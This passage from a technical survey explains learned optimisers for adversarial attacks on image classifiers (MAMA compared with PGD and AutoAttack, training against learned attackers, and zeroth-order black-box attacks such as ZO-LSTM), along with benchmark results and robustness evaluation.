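PGD moves pixel B by the full step even though its gradient is 200 times smaller than pixel A's. A learned rule might move B less, for example because the gradient there has changed sign several times, which makes its current direction unreliable.

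A learned rule will not necessarily beat PGD's sign step. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the sign step would be the best one, because it moves every pixel as far as $\alpha$ allows in the direction that raises the loss. In the example, a linear estimate gives PGD a slightly larger increase than the learned rule. A learned rule can therefore do better only because the loss is curved, either by avoiding steps that overshoot or by accepting a smaller increase now for a better position several steps later. A rule meta-trained to maximise the loss after one small step would probably end up close to PGD.

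### Training through the projection

Meta-training has to find out how the LSTM's outputs affected the loss, and the projection gets in the way. For pixel A, any output above 0.5 gives the same result, a change of +8. The derivative of the pixel's new value with respect to the output is therefore

$$\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial u_t} = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the pixel stays within the limit}\\ 0 & \text{if the projection clips it}\end{cases}$$

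With these settings, a pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit after four PGD steps. In a run of 20 steps, the projection would clip it in the remaining 16, which would contribute nothing to the meta-gradient. The clipping also stops the meta-gradient from passing back to earlier steps, because a slightly different position before a clipped step leads to the same position after it.

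Yang and colleagues avoid this with a straight-through estimator. The attack still clips pixels, but backpropagation treats the projection as if it had changed nothing, so the derivative is $\alpha$ in both cases. Suppose the attack would have ended with a higher loss if pixel A had stayed at +6. The true derivative is zero, so it would not change the LSTM. The straight-through derivative is nonzero, so meta-training lowers the output.

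The estimate is wrong in the opposite case, where a higher value of pixel A would raise the loss further. The straight-through derivative then pushes the optimiser towards an even larger output, although the projection would cancel the increase. This does no harm at pixel A, but the optimiser uses the same weights for every pixel, so the error could also lengthen the steps at other pixels.

A second addition to meta-training can hold this in check. The objective rewards a high attack loss and subtracts the penalty

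$$\lambda\,\left\|u_t - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t)\right\|^2$$

which grows as the learned output moves away from PGD's. In the two-pixel example, the squared distance is $(0.9-1)^2 + (-0.2+1)^2 = 0.65$, nearly all of it from pixel B. With a very large $\lambda$ the LSTM would simply copy PGD, and with $\lambda = 0$ it would have to discover a working attack from scratch. The penalty plays the same part as imitation of Adam in the meta-training of general-purpose optimisers. It also has a cost, since a rule that has to stay close to PGD can't stray far enough to find a very different kind of attack.

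### One defence or several

The simpler version of the method, BMA, meta-trains the LSTM on a single defended classifier and then attacks that same classifier, which is the most favourable setting for a learned optimiser. Yang and colleagues combined the learned rule with several existing attacks and report that it consistently made them stronger.

BMA was meta-trained on CIFAR-10 test images, which would normally invalidate a result. However, the measured robust accuracy remains a valid upper bound, because an adversarial example within the perturbation limit proves that the classifier errs near that image, however the attacker found it. A coordinate-wise LSTM would also have difficulty memorising the images, since it receives the gradient of one colour value at a time, without its position. The BMA results can't establish how well the learned rule would work on new images.

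A rule fitted to one defence may exploit quirks of that defence. MAMA therefore meta-trains on several, and at each iteration splits them into a meta-train set and a meta-test set. Let $J_A(\phi)$ be the objective on the first set and $J_B(\phi)$ the objective on the second. The method makes a trial update using only the first set,

$$\phi' = \phi + \beta\,\nabla J_A(\phi)$$

and then evaluates $J_B(\phi')$, the performance of the updated rule on defences that played no part in the update. The actual change to $\phi$ takes both objectives into account. MAML likewise measures the loss after a step, but MAMA does not train its LSTM any further once the attack begins.

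A first-order approximation shows why this should help the rule to generalise:

$$J_B(\phi') \approx J_B(\phi) + \beta\,\nabla J_A(\phi)^{\top}\,\nabla J_B(\phi)$$

The last term is positive when the same change to the LSTM improves the attack on both sets of defences, and negative when a change that improves it on one set weakens it on the other. Maximising the whole expression therefore steers $\phi$ towards rules for which the two gradients point in similar directions. Plain training on all the defences together would maximise the average objective but would not reward this alignment. However, Yang and colleagues had only four defences to split in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so each set contained at most three examples from which to learn what defences have in common.

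### AutoAttack and diversified starting points

Yang and colleagues had to beat more than plain PGD to show that MAMA is a stronger attack. The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, so the ensemble is at least as strong as its best member on every image.

Its first member is a version of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point found so far. The second runs the same algorithm with a different loss. Let $z_i$ be the classifier's raw score for label $i$, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the largest and third-largest scores. The basic form of this loss is

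$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

With scores of 10 for the correct label, 4 for the next and 2 for the third, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is $-(10-4)/(10-2) = -0.75$. If a defence multiplies all its scores by 100, the loss stays at $-0.75$. With cross-entropy loss, the same scaling makes the probability of the correct label round to 1, so the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims at particular wrong labels in turn.

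The third member searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so it can expose defences that merely make gradients useless.

MAMA also had help from a hand-designed technique, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which chooses better starting points. The random noise from which PGD usually starts hardly changes the scores of a robust classifier, so many random starts are nearly the same start as far as the classifier's output is concerned. ODI draws a random vector $w$ with one entry per label, and for a few steps moves the image to increase

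$$w^{\top} z(x)$$

If $w$ has a large positive entry for "ship" and a large negative one for "dog", these steps raise the ship score and lower the dog score. The main attack then starts from the resulting input. Each restart draws a new $w$, so the runs begin in different parts of the output space and are more likely to end at different wrong labels.

### Twelve defences on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues compared the attacks on 12 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. Four of these were used to meta-train MAMA, and the other eight were new to it. MAMA, which here means ODI followed by the learned rule, produced the lowest robust accuracy on all 12. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image.

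| MAMA compared with | Reduction in robust accuracy (points) | Additional images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.03 to 0.40 | 3 to 40 |
| ODI without the learned rule | 0.05 to 0.18 | 5 to 18 |

The second row is the most important ablation because it removes the learned rule and keeps the diversified start. It also limits how much of the gain in the first row can come from learning. On the defence where MAMA beat AutoAttack by 0.40 points, the learned rule can account for at most 0.18 points, so ODI alone must have been at least 0.22 points better than AutoAttack. On the defence with the smallest gain, 0.03 points, ODI alone must have been slightly worse than AutoAttack, and adding the learned rule made the attack slightly better than AutoAttack.

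The evidence suggests that the differences of 5 to 18 images are more than noise. Yang and colleagues report a variation of about 0.01 points, or one image, between repeated runs, and every gain over ODI is at least five times that. However, they measured this variation on a different attack, BMA with a margin loss and only 20 steps, so it is a rough guide to the noise in the 12-defence comparison. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence. If the learned rule made no difference, MAMA would beat ODI on all 12 defences about once in 4,096 times. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the defences share their test images and are not independent trials.

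The gains over AutoAttack are less certain. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers, and its late-2020 edition includes two of the 12. It lists HYDRA, a method for removing connections from a robust network, at 57.14%, and YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training, at 44.83%. Against these figures, MAMA's advantage is 0.02 points on HYDRA and 0.01 on YOPO, less than in Yang and colleagues' comparison. These gaps amount to one or two images, which is no more than AutoAttack's result seems to vary between evaluations.

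Other attacks have also done slightly better than AutoAttack. For five defences on the same leaderboard, RobustBench gives the robust accuracy from the defence's own paper because the evaluation there found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. The differences range from 0.01 to 0.06 points, so on some defences existing attacks already matched the lower end of MAMA's gains without any meta-training.

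All these numbers are net differences. Two attacks that each fail on 5,700 images may fail on different ones, and an image is not robust if either attack succeeds on it. The tightest bound on robust accuracy therefore comes from running both attacks and counting only the images that survive both, which may lower the estimate by more than the gap between the two totals.

### What the lower cost includes

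MAMA needs about 2,000 forward passes (runs of the classifier on one input) per image, compared with 7,400 for AutoAttack. Little of this reduction comes from learning, since ODI with the same number of restarts and steps would also need about 2,000.

The ratio also overstates the saving in computation. A gradient step needs both a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass typically takes about twice as long. Square Attack needs only forward passes and normally makes up to 5,000 of them. If AutoAttack's total includes those 5,000, and every other pass in either attack comes with a backward pass, then AutoAttack takes the equivalent of 12,200 forward passes and MAMA 6,000. MAMA therefore saves about half of the computation rather than nearly three quarters. In practice, AutoAttack also skips the later attacks on any image that an earlier one has broken.

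The LSTM adds very little computation to each step. If it has about 5,000 weights, like the one from 2016, running it on 3,072 colour values takes some 15 million multiplications. A forward pass through WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture for CIFAR-10 defences, takes about five billion. This comparison leaves out meta-training, but it fits Yang and colleagues' statement that their method adds little computation.

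The learned rule adds so little computation per step that even a gain of five images could be worthwhile. But if two or three more ODI restarts would find the same five images, the rule saves only those restarts, and an evaluator testing a single defence would do better to run them than to meta-train an optimiser.

Hand-designed attacks have also come to need less computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that PGD may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately, and uses its fixed step size to stop many runs early without weakening the attack. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current image, so once it returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same steps forever and running it further is useless. An LSTM's memory can differ between two visits to the same point, so a learned rule might escape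 such a loop, but a repeated point doesn't prove that it is stuck.

### Stronger defences since 2021

The classifiers in MAMA's comparison date from 2021 or earlier, and the best defences have improved by far more than any attack in that comparison. In late 2020 the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, was about 65.9%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended models on this list, published from 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unperturbed images.

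Sources from 2026 disagree about which model is first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different WideResNet-94-16 first, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The two 2026 papers may have used different versions of the leaderboard. These models are more than a point apart, so even MAMA's largest gain over AutoAttack, 0.40 points, would be unlikely to reverse their order. Small differences between attacks can matter further down the leaderboard. In the 2020 list, ranks 15 to 18 ran from 53.57% to 53.34%, so an attack that lowered one of these scores by 0.2 points without changing the others would have changed the ranking.

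Common shortcuts in evaluation can change the measured accuracy more than the choice between MAMA and AutoAttack does. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only three of AutoAttack's component attacks on a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the official ones.

There may also be less room for stronger attacks than the remaining 75% suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robustness from the size of the model and the amount and quality of training data, and the predicted robustness levels off at about 90%. They also showed people the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under attack levels off near 90% too. Some of the perturbed images no longer looked like their original label. At this limit of 8/255, some of the errors an attack counts may therefore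 be correct classifications of an altered image. An optimiser trained only to raise the loss is not penalised for producing such images.

### Learned attacks after MAMA

MAMA seems to have had few direct successors. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a recurrent update rule for white-box attacks on classifiers, although several use parts of the idea.

The closest example is *L2O-CCG* (2026), which attacks plans instead of classifiers. In adaptive robust optimisation, a planner fixes some decisions before uncertain quantities become known and adjusts others afterwards. The adversary looks for the values of those quantities, within a permitted set, that are worst for the plan. This has the same form as finding the worst perturbation within $\epsilon$. The method first trains a neural network to approximate the cost and provide gradients, then meta-trains an optimiser by unrolling a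 fixed number of adversarial steps. In use, the optimiser runs from several random starting points and keeps the worst case it finds.

Other recent work learns how to direct existing attacks without changing their update rules. *DASH* (2025) learns how much weight to give each of several base attacks, and chains the combinations into stages. Against a robust CIFAR-100 classifier, adding a second stage raised the success rate from 72.85% to 100%. It also made the changes more visible, lowering a standard measure of similarity to the original image from 98.48 to 94.59, so the higher success rate is partly the result of larger changes. The learned weights also worked on other models and datasets.

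*RLGPA* (2026) trains a planner for a black-box attack that receives only the predicted label and tries to change as few values as possible. The planner practised on up to 120 images. The evaluation separates learning from chance unusually well, because the experimenters froze the planner at several points and tested it on the same 20 images, none of which it had practised on. The median number of changes fell from 165 without practice to 23 after 40 images, then only to 21.5 after 120. The success rate under a tight limit on changes rose from 0.20 to 0.65, or from 4 of the 20 images to 13. The improvement is large, though 20 images is a very small test.

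An earlier study suggests that learning an update rule might help more with universal perturbations, each of which fools a classifier on many images, than it did in MAMA. *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) combined a learned optimiser with MAML to find such perturbations. It reported that the combination had a 50% higher success rate than baselines such as PGD and was 37% faster than an ordinary learned optimiser or MAML alone. A universal perturbation has to work on images that the attacker did not use to compute it, so experience from other tasks can supply information that the current gradients lack. In MAMA's setting, the attacker has the exact image and gradient, and PGD already makes good use of both.

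Meanwhile, work on hand-designed rules has continued. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from the observation that PGD's sign step is a gradient step with an unusual step size. For one pixel,

$$\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t) = \frac{\nabla_t}{\sqrt{\nabla_t^2}}$$

so PGD divides each gradient by its own size. If the denominator instead contains the sum of all squared gradients so far, the rule becomes AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam. Their attack, AdaMI, uses momentum to build the denominator, and they report that its perturbations fool other networks more often than those of earlier methods. This is a change that an LSTM with access to past gradients could in principle have learned, but as a formula it needs no meta-training. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) likewise modifies sign-based attacks by hand, shrinking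 their steps over the run. It also points out that a series of increasingly elaborate attacks on models that combine images and text all still use PGD as their optimiser.

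## Does training against a learned attacker make a classifier more robust?

MAMA attacks trained classifiers, but a learned attack can also run during training and supply the perturbed images that the classifier learns from. Two research groups trained classifiers this way around 2020. One reported gains in robust accuracy of roughly one or two percentage points over training against PGD, and the other reported larger gains. Both measured robustness with weaker attacks than AutoAttack, so the true gains may be smaller.

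### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used for their robust networks, looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current classifier. Each training iteration perturbs a batch of images with an attack of about ten steps, then takes one gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

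No practical attack is certain to find the maximum loss, so training minimises the loss the attack finds, which can be lower than the worst case. Suppose the worst-case loss on an image is 2.0 and the attack finds a perturbation with a loss of 1.8. A change to the weights that lowers these figures to 1.7 and 1.5 makes the classifier more robust. Another change might leave the worst case at 2.0 but make the attack find only 1.0. The second change would reduce the training loss more, although it only makes the attack less effective. A stronger inner attack limits how far the training loss can fall without the classifier becoming more robust.

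TRADES, a variant from 2019, separates accuracy from robustness:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The second measures how far a perturbation can move the classifier's output, whether or not that output was right. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness and usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. TRADES also needs an inner attack, normally PGD.

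### Better step sizes on MNIST

In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh first checked whether a better inner attack helps at all, without any learned network. They kept ten-step PGD but chose each step size by backtracking line search. With $p$ for the gradient, the search starts from a large step size $\alpha$ and halves it until the loss rises enough:

$$L(x' + \alpha p) \ge L(x') + 10^{-4}\,\alpha\, p^\top p$$

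On MNIST, a classifier trained with ordinary PGD had a robust accuracy of 87.33% under PGD, and one trained with the line search had 88.71%. When the test attack also used the line search, the two scored 86.09% and 88.00%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on testing with the attack used in training.

This supports the idea that the inner attack matters, but it is a small test on one dataset. The baseline was also weak compared with Xiong and Hsieh's main MNIST experiment, where PGD training of a different network reached 94.89% accuracy under a ten-step attack. A line search needs several extra loss evaluations at every step, which makes it too slow for routine training. Xiong and Hsieh hoped that a learned optimiser could choose good steps without these evaluations.

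### A convolutional attacker

*Machine vs Machine* (2017) described a min-max game between a classifier and an attack network. Jiang, Chen and colleagues later gave the attack network more information in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2020), which first circulated in 2018 and whose conference version appeared in 2021 as *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*. Their attacker is a convolutional network that produces the whole perturbation in one step. Its last layer keeps every value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the perturbation needs no projection. The two networks train together, the attacker to raise the loss and the classifier to lower it.

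The learned attacker was tried in three versions. The first receives only the image, and the second also receives the gradient of the loss at that image. The third applies the second network twice, recomputing the gradient in between, which makes it the closest of the three to a learned optimiser.

The clearest comparison is on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred categories), where Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves. The CW attack in the table, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses a margin loss. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

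| Attack used in training | Unperturbed | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 62.68 | 23.75 | 22.06 | 25.95 |
| Learned, one gradient | 62.18 | 28.67 | 26.69 | 29.65 |
| Learned, two gradients | 60.95 | 31.03 | 29.75 | 32.28 |

On CIFAR-10, the two-gradient version reached 54.32% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for PGD training. The PGD training figure comes from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so differences in the training set-up may explain part of the gap.

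Training was also faster with the learned attackers, which need only one or two classifier gradients per image, while PGD needs ten. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 1,311 seconds with PGD, 618 with the one-gradient attacker and 805 with the two-gradient attacker.

### A recurrent attacker with 120 parameters

Xiong and Hsieh replaced PGD with a much smaller network, a plain recurrent one with 10 hidden units that works coordinate-wise. It updates its state $h$ from the gradient $g_t$ and computes a step $u_t$ from that state:

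$$h \leftarrow \tanh(U g_t + W h + b_2), \qquad u_t = \tanh(V h + b_1)$$

Xiong and Hsieh then removed the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Near a maximum inside the allowed range, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the attack should stop moving. With the biases, the network would still take a step of $\tanh(b_1)$ when the gradient and state were both zero. If $b_1$ were 0.01 and $\epsilon$ were 8/255 (about 0.031), the whole image would become brighter by 0.01 at each step and reach the limit on the fourth, because every colour value shares the same weights. Xiong and Hsieh thought that runs of ten steps were too short for the network to learn biases of exactly zero. Without biases, reversing the sign of every gradient also reverses every step, as it does in PGD.

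The remaining parameters are $U$ and $V$, with 10 weights each, and $W$, with 100, for a total of 120. The network has no separate step size, so its output sets both the direction and the length of each step.

Each run has ten steps, and the meta-loss weights the loss at step $t$ by $t$, so the last five steps account for 73% of the total weight. Xiong and Hsieh found that this worked better than counting only the final loss, because it also rewards fast progress. They had no trouble with exploding meta-gradients over so few steps.

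After each batch, training updates the optimiser to raise the weighted loss and the classifier to lower the loss on the final perturbed images. This suits a learned optimiser well because it only attacks an architecture it was trained on, although it must adapt as the classifier changes.

Xiong and Hsieh attacked each CIFAR-10 and MNIST classifier with 10-step and 100-step PGD, 100-step CW, and two learned attacks, one of them their own. They trained each classifier five times and reported the lowest accuracy. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack, in per cent.

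| Dataset and classifier | PGD training | Same, learned attack | TRADES | Same, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 94.28 | 95.51 | 95.50 | 95.80 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.75 | 42.89 | 45.95 | 47.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 45.13 | 45.98 | 52.68 | 54.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4.88 | 6.04 | 4.80 | 5.79 |

The learned attack helped in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The consistency is encouraging, but Xiong and Hsieh do not report how much the five runs varied, so some of the smaller gains may not be real. The results on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, are weak evidence about useful robustness because those classifiers had only two epochs of adversarial training and the test perturbations were five times as large as the training ones.

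On the Wide ResNet, the gain over TRADES came with a drop in accuracy on unperturbed images, from 85.89% to 84.21%. Lowering $\lambda$ in ordinary TRADES also increases robustness while reducing accuracy on unperturbed images, so a fair test would compare the two methods at equal accuracy on those images. On VGG-16, accuracy on unperturbed images rose instead, from 78.08% to 80.76%.

### Training time

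On VGG-16, an epoch with the recurrent attacker took 268.5 seconds, compared with 1,972 for an earlier convolutional method with 500,944 parameters. Jang, Zhao and colleagues (not Jiang and colleagues) proposed that method in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019). In Xiong and Hsieh's tests, it was also less robust than plain PGD training on all three MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. On VGG-16 it reached 34.27%, compared with 40.75% for PGD training, although Jang and colleagues had reported better robustness in their own experiments. Replacing PGD with a learned attacker is not enough by itself to make a classifier more robust.

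Plain PGD training took 122 seconds per epoch. Using the recurrent attacker more than doubled that time, because it still needs ten classifier gradients per image and must itself be trained. With TRADES, the time per epoch rose from 189 to 444 seconds.

The comparison lacks a baseline that uses PGD training with the same amount of computation. In 268 seconds, PGD could take more than 20 steps per image instead of ten. Xiong and Hsieh's attack results suggest that the extra steps might close much of the gap. Against the PGD-trained VGG-16, ten-step PGD left 42.32% of images correctly classified, ten steps of the learned rule left 41.07%, and 100-step PGD left 40.75%. The learned rule makes more progress per step, but PGD finds similarly effective perturbations when given more steps.

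### Learning the classifier's updates instead

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, used a learned optimiser for the minimisation in the min-max problem. An LSTM of the 2016 design updates the classifier's weights, while standard attacks compute the perturbations. The LSTM's meta-training loss includes perturbed images. The trained LSTM then trains a new classifier on unperturbed images only, in the hope that its updates will still favour robust weights. If this worked, later training runs would not need the attack.

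There is little evidence that Serban and colleagues' LSTM optimiser makes classifiers more robust. They published curves of the loss on perturbed images but no robust accuracies. On MNIST, each run trained a network with 20 hidden units for 100 steps. The LSTM did about as well as Adam and sometimes better, and on CIFAR-10 with PGD perturbations the improvements were small. A lower loss so early in a run may only mean that the network is learning faster. An LSTM meta-trained without perturbed images did clearly worse on them. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that their LSTM, like the 2016 design, has trouble with new activation functions and architectures, which limits its reuse.

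### How strong were the test attacks?

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xiong and Hsieh tested their classifiers with AutoAttack, which first appeared in March 2020, the date on Jiang and colleagues' revised paper. The code Jiang and colleagues released for the 2021 version has attack scripts only for PGD and CW. It is unclear whether anyone has since run AutoAttack on either group's classifiers. Such a test would now be routine, since RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Yang and colleagues discuss Xiong and Hsieh's method at length, but none of the defences they attacked with MAMA was trained against a learned attacker.

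The choice of attack could easily change the conclusion. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but two, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10 points. They also compared individual attacks on 43 classifiers. The best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. An automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%. The drop varies from one classifier to another, so a stronger attack could remove the measured advantage of training against a learned attacker.

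In Xiong and Hsieh's results for TRADES on the Wide ResNet, much of the improvement from training with the learned attacker seems specific to attacks that use cross-entropy, as the learned attacker did. Robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points under 100-step PGD, from 52.68% to 55.68%, but by only 0.4 points under CW, from 53.68% to 54.11%. The 1.4-point gain in the table compares the PGD result without the learned attacker to the CW result with it.

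Jiang and colleagues also combined their attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs images towards the features of other images and changes the labels too, and reported 73.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under CW. This is hard to believe, because the top result on RobustBench's list in late 2020 was about 65.9%. Their baseline without the learned attacker fell from 75.33% under 20-step PGD to 61.69% under 100-step CW, so its measured robustness depended heavily on the attack used.

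### Can a classifier exploit its own attacker?

A classifier trained against one attacker can learn to defeat that attacker but remain vulnerable to others. One version of Jiang and colleagues' attacker received only the image, without gradients, so it had no direct information about how the classifier was changing. The classifier trained against it scored 94.53% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images but 0.01% under 20-step PGD. One-step gradient attacks have a similar problem, known as label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label and the classifier learns to use it.

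Attackers that receive gradients did not fail in this way. The VGG-16 that Xiong and Hsieh trained against their recurrent attacker scored 43.21% under ten steps of that attacker and 44.98% under ten steps of PGD, so the recurrent attacker was still stronger than PGD. Jiang and colleagues' two-gradient classifier likewise scored 52.71% under its own attacker and 54.32% under 20-step PGD.

These tests can't detect a classifier that has become harder to attack with cross-entropy gradients in general, because its own attacker and PGD would both be less effective against it. An appendix to Jiang and colleagues' paper contains a likely example. They tried a smaller attacker that shrinks the image internally. With one gradient as input, it produced a CIFAR-10 classifier that seemed better under 20-step PGD, scoring 53.02% compared with 51.17% for the main design. But under CW, that classifier scored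 42.72%, compared with 53.5% for the main design.

Jiang and colleagues checked for such problems by working through a published checklist for evaluating defences. They found none of the usual warning signs: black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones, 100,000 random perturbations per image did little damage, and PGD succeeded on every image once the perturbations were large enough. Xiong and Hsieh also found that perturbations computed on other networks did much less damage than white-box attacks. These checks make a complete failure unlikely, but they are less useful for confirming a gain of one or two points. Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow the same checklist could overestimate robustness.

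## How does a learned optimiser attack when it sees only the model's outputs?

If a black-box model returns a score for each label, an attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation, because it uses a function's values but not its derivatives. *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Ruan, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) feeds such estimates to a learned optimiser called ZO-LSTM, and trains a second network to choose where to take the measurements.

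ZO-LSTM starts from an estimated gradient, so it can work coordinate-wise on images of any size, unlike the 2017 optimiser that Chen, Hoffman and colleagues trained on function values.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Let $f(x)$ be the attack loss, which the attacker computes from the model's scores for the image $x$. The attacker draws a random vector $u$ with one normally distributed entry per colour value, moves the image a tiny distance along it, and measures how fast the loss changes. Doing this for $q$ directions gives the estimate

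$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+r u_i)-f(x)}{r}\,u_i$$

where $r$ is a small constant. The fraction is the slope of the loss along $u_i$, and multiplying by $u_i$ turns that single number back into a vector the size of the image. Each estimate takes $q+1$ queries, one per direction and one for the unchanged image.

For example, the loss $3x_1 + x_2$ has gradient $(3, 1)$. Along the direction $(1, 1)$ the slope is 4, which gives the estimate $(4, 4)$. Along $(1, -1)$ the slope is 2, which gives $(2, -2)$. Both estimates are wrong, and the second has the wrong sign for $x_2$, but their average is the true gradient.

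An image has far more than two coordinates. Write $g_k$ for the true partial derivative at coordinate $k$. A single direction estimates it as $u_k^2 g_k$ plus a term $u_k u_j g_j$ for every other coordinate $j$. These extra terms average to zero over many directions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 of them for each colour value, and a few dozen directions are not enough to cancel them. *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) derives the size of the error for a quadratic loss. With $d$ coordinates, the variance of a single estimate is

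$$(d+1)\,\|g\|^2$$

and averaging $q$ independent directions divides it by $q$. (The derivation measures the slope on both sides of $x$, which makes little difference when $r$ is small.)

With $d = 3{,}072$ and $q = 50$, the variance is about 61 times the squared length of the gradient. The typical error is nearly eight times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 83 degrees away from it. Measuring the slopes more precisely would not help much. According to *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), the variance for random directions of fixed length is still $(d-1)\|g\|^2$ even when the slopes are exact.

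Attacks can work with such estimates because the errors partly cancel over many small steps. Images are also a fairly easy case. In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) describe them as relatively low-dimensional compared with a neural network's weights, and credit black-box attacks with establishing zeroth-order methods in deep learning.

The attacker could instead change one colour value at a time. This gives a nearly exact gradient but takes 3,073 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also points out that $r$ can't be arbitrarily small, because noise in the system would then dominate the difference between the two function values.

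Most hand-designed attacks of this kind put $\hat g$ into a familiar update rule. ZO-SGD takes a plain gradient step, ZO-signSGD uses only the signs, as PGD does, and ZO-ADAM applies Adam's formula. These attacks can need many queries. Liu and colleagues' primer compares four of them on a handful of ImageNet photographs, where the first success took between 50 and 53,300 queries. Query counts are hard to compare without perturbation sizes, because a faster attack may produce a larger perturbation. On a photograph of a brambling (a small finch), the fastest attack needed 7,640 queries and the slowest 53,300, but the slowest one's perturbation was less than a quarter as long.

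### Two small networks

ZO-LSTM replaces the hand-designed update with one LSTM and the fixed sampling of directions with another. Ruan and colleagues call them the UpdateRNN and the QueryRNN:

$$\Delta x_t = \text{UpdateRNN}(\hat g_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta x_t, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \text{QueryRNN}(\hat g_t,\, \Delta x_t)$$

The UpdateRNN does the same job as the 2016 optimiser but receives a noisy estimate of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. Its memory can average out the errors over several steps, as momentum does.

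The QueryRNN outputs $\Sigma$, a list with one variance per colour value, and the attacker draws the next directions from a normal distribution with those variances. If recent estimates or updates have been large at a pixel, the QueryRNN can raise the variance there so that the next measurements change that pixel more. Both networks work coordinate-wise, and each has a single layer of 10 units and roughly 500 weights.

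Better sampling could improve the gradient estimate without using more queries. Suppose that only 100 of the 3,072 colour values affect the loss. Fifty directions spread over the whole image give an estimate whose cosine similarity with the gradient is about 0.13 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Fifty directions confined to those 100 values give about 0.58.

Concentrating the search also introduces a bias. For small $r$, the average of the estimate is $\Sigma g$ instead of $g$, which exaggerates the high-variance coordinates and shrinks the others. This average still points downhill as long as every variance is positive. But a coordinate whose variance is close to zero hardly moves or shows up in the estimates, so the QueryRNN gets little evidence that the coordinate has become important. Ruan and colleagues warn that too much bias can leave the attack stuck at a bad local optimum.

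Ruan and colleagues therefore sample with the QueryRNN's variances with probability 0.5 at each step of an attack, and otherwise with equal variances for all coordinates. They also rescale the variances to keep the directions at about their usual length. On MNIST, raising this probability made the first success come sooner but increased the loss. The loss changed much less than the speed did, so a probability above 0.5 might have been better, but they did not tune it.

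### Meta-training with gradients

The meta-loss adds up the attack loss along the run and penalises extreme variances:

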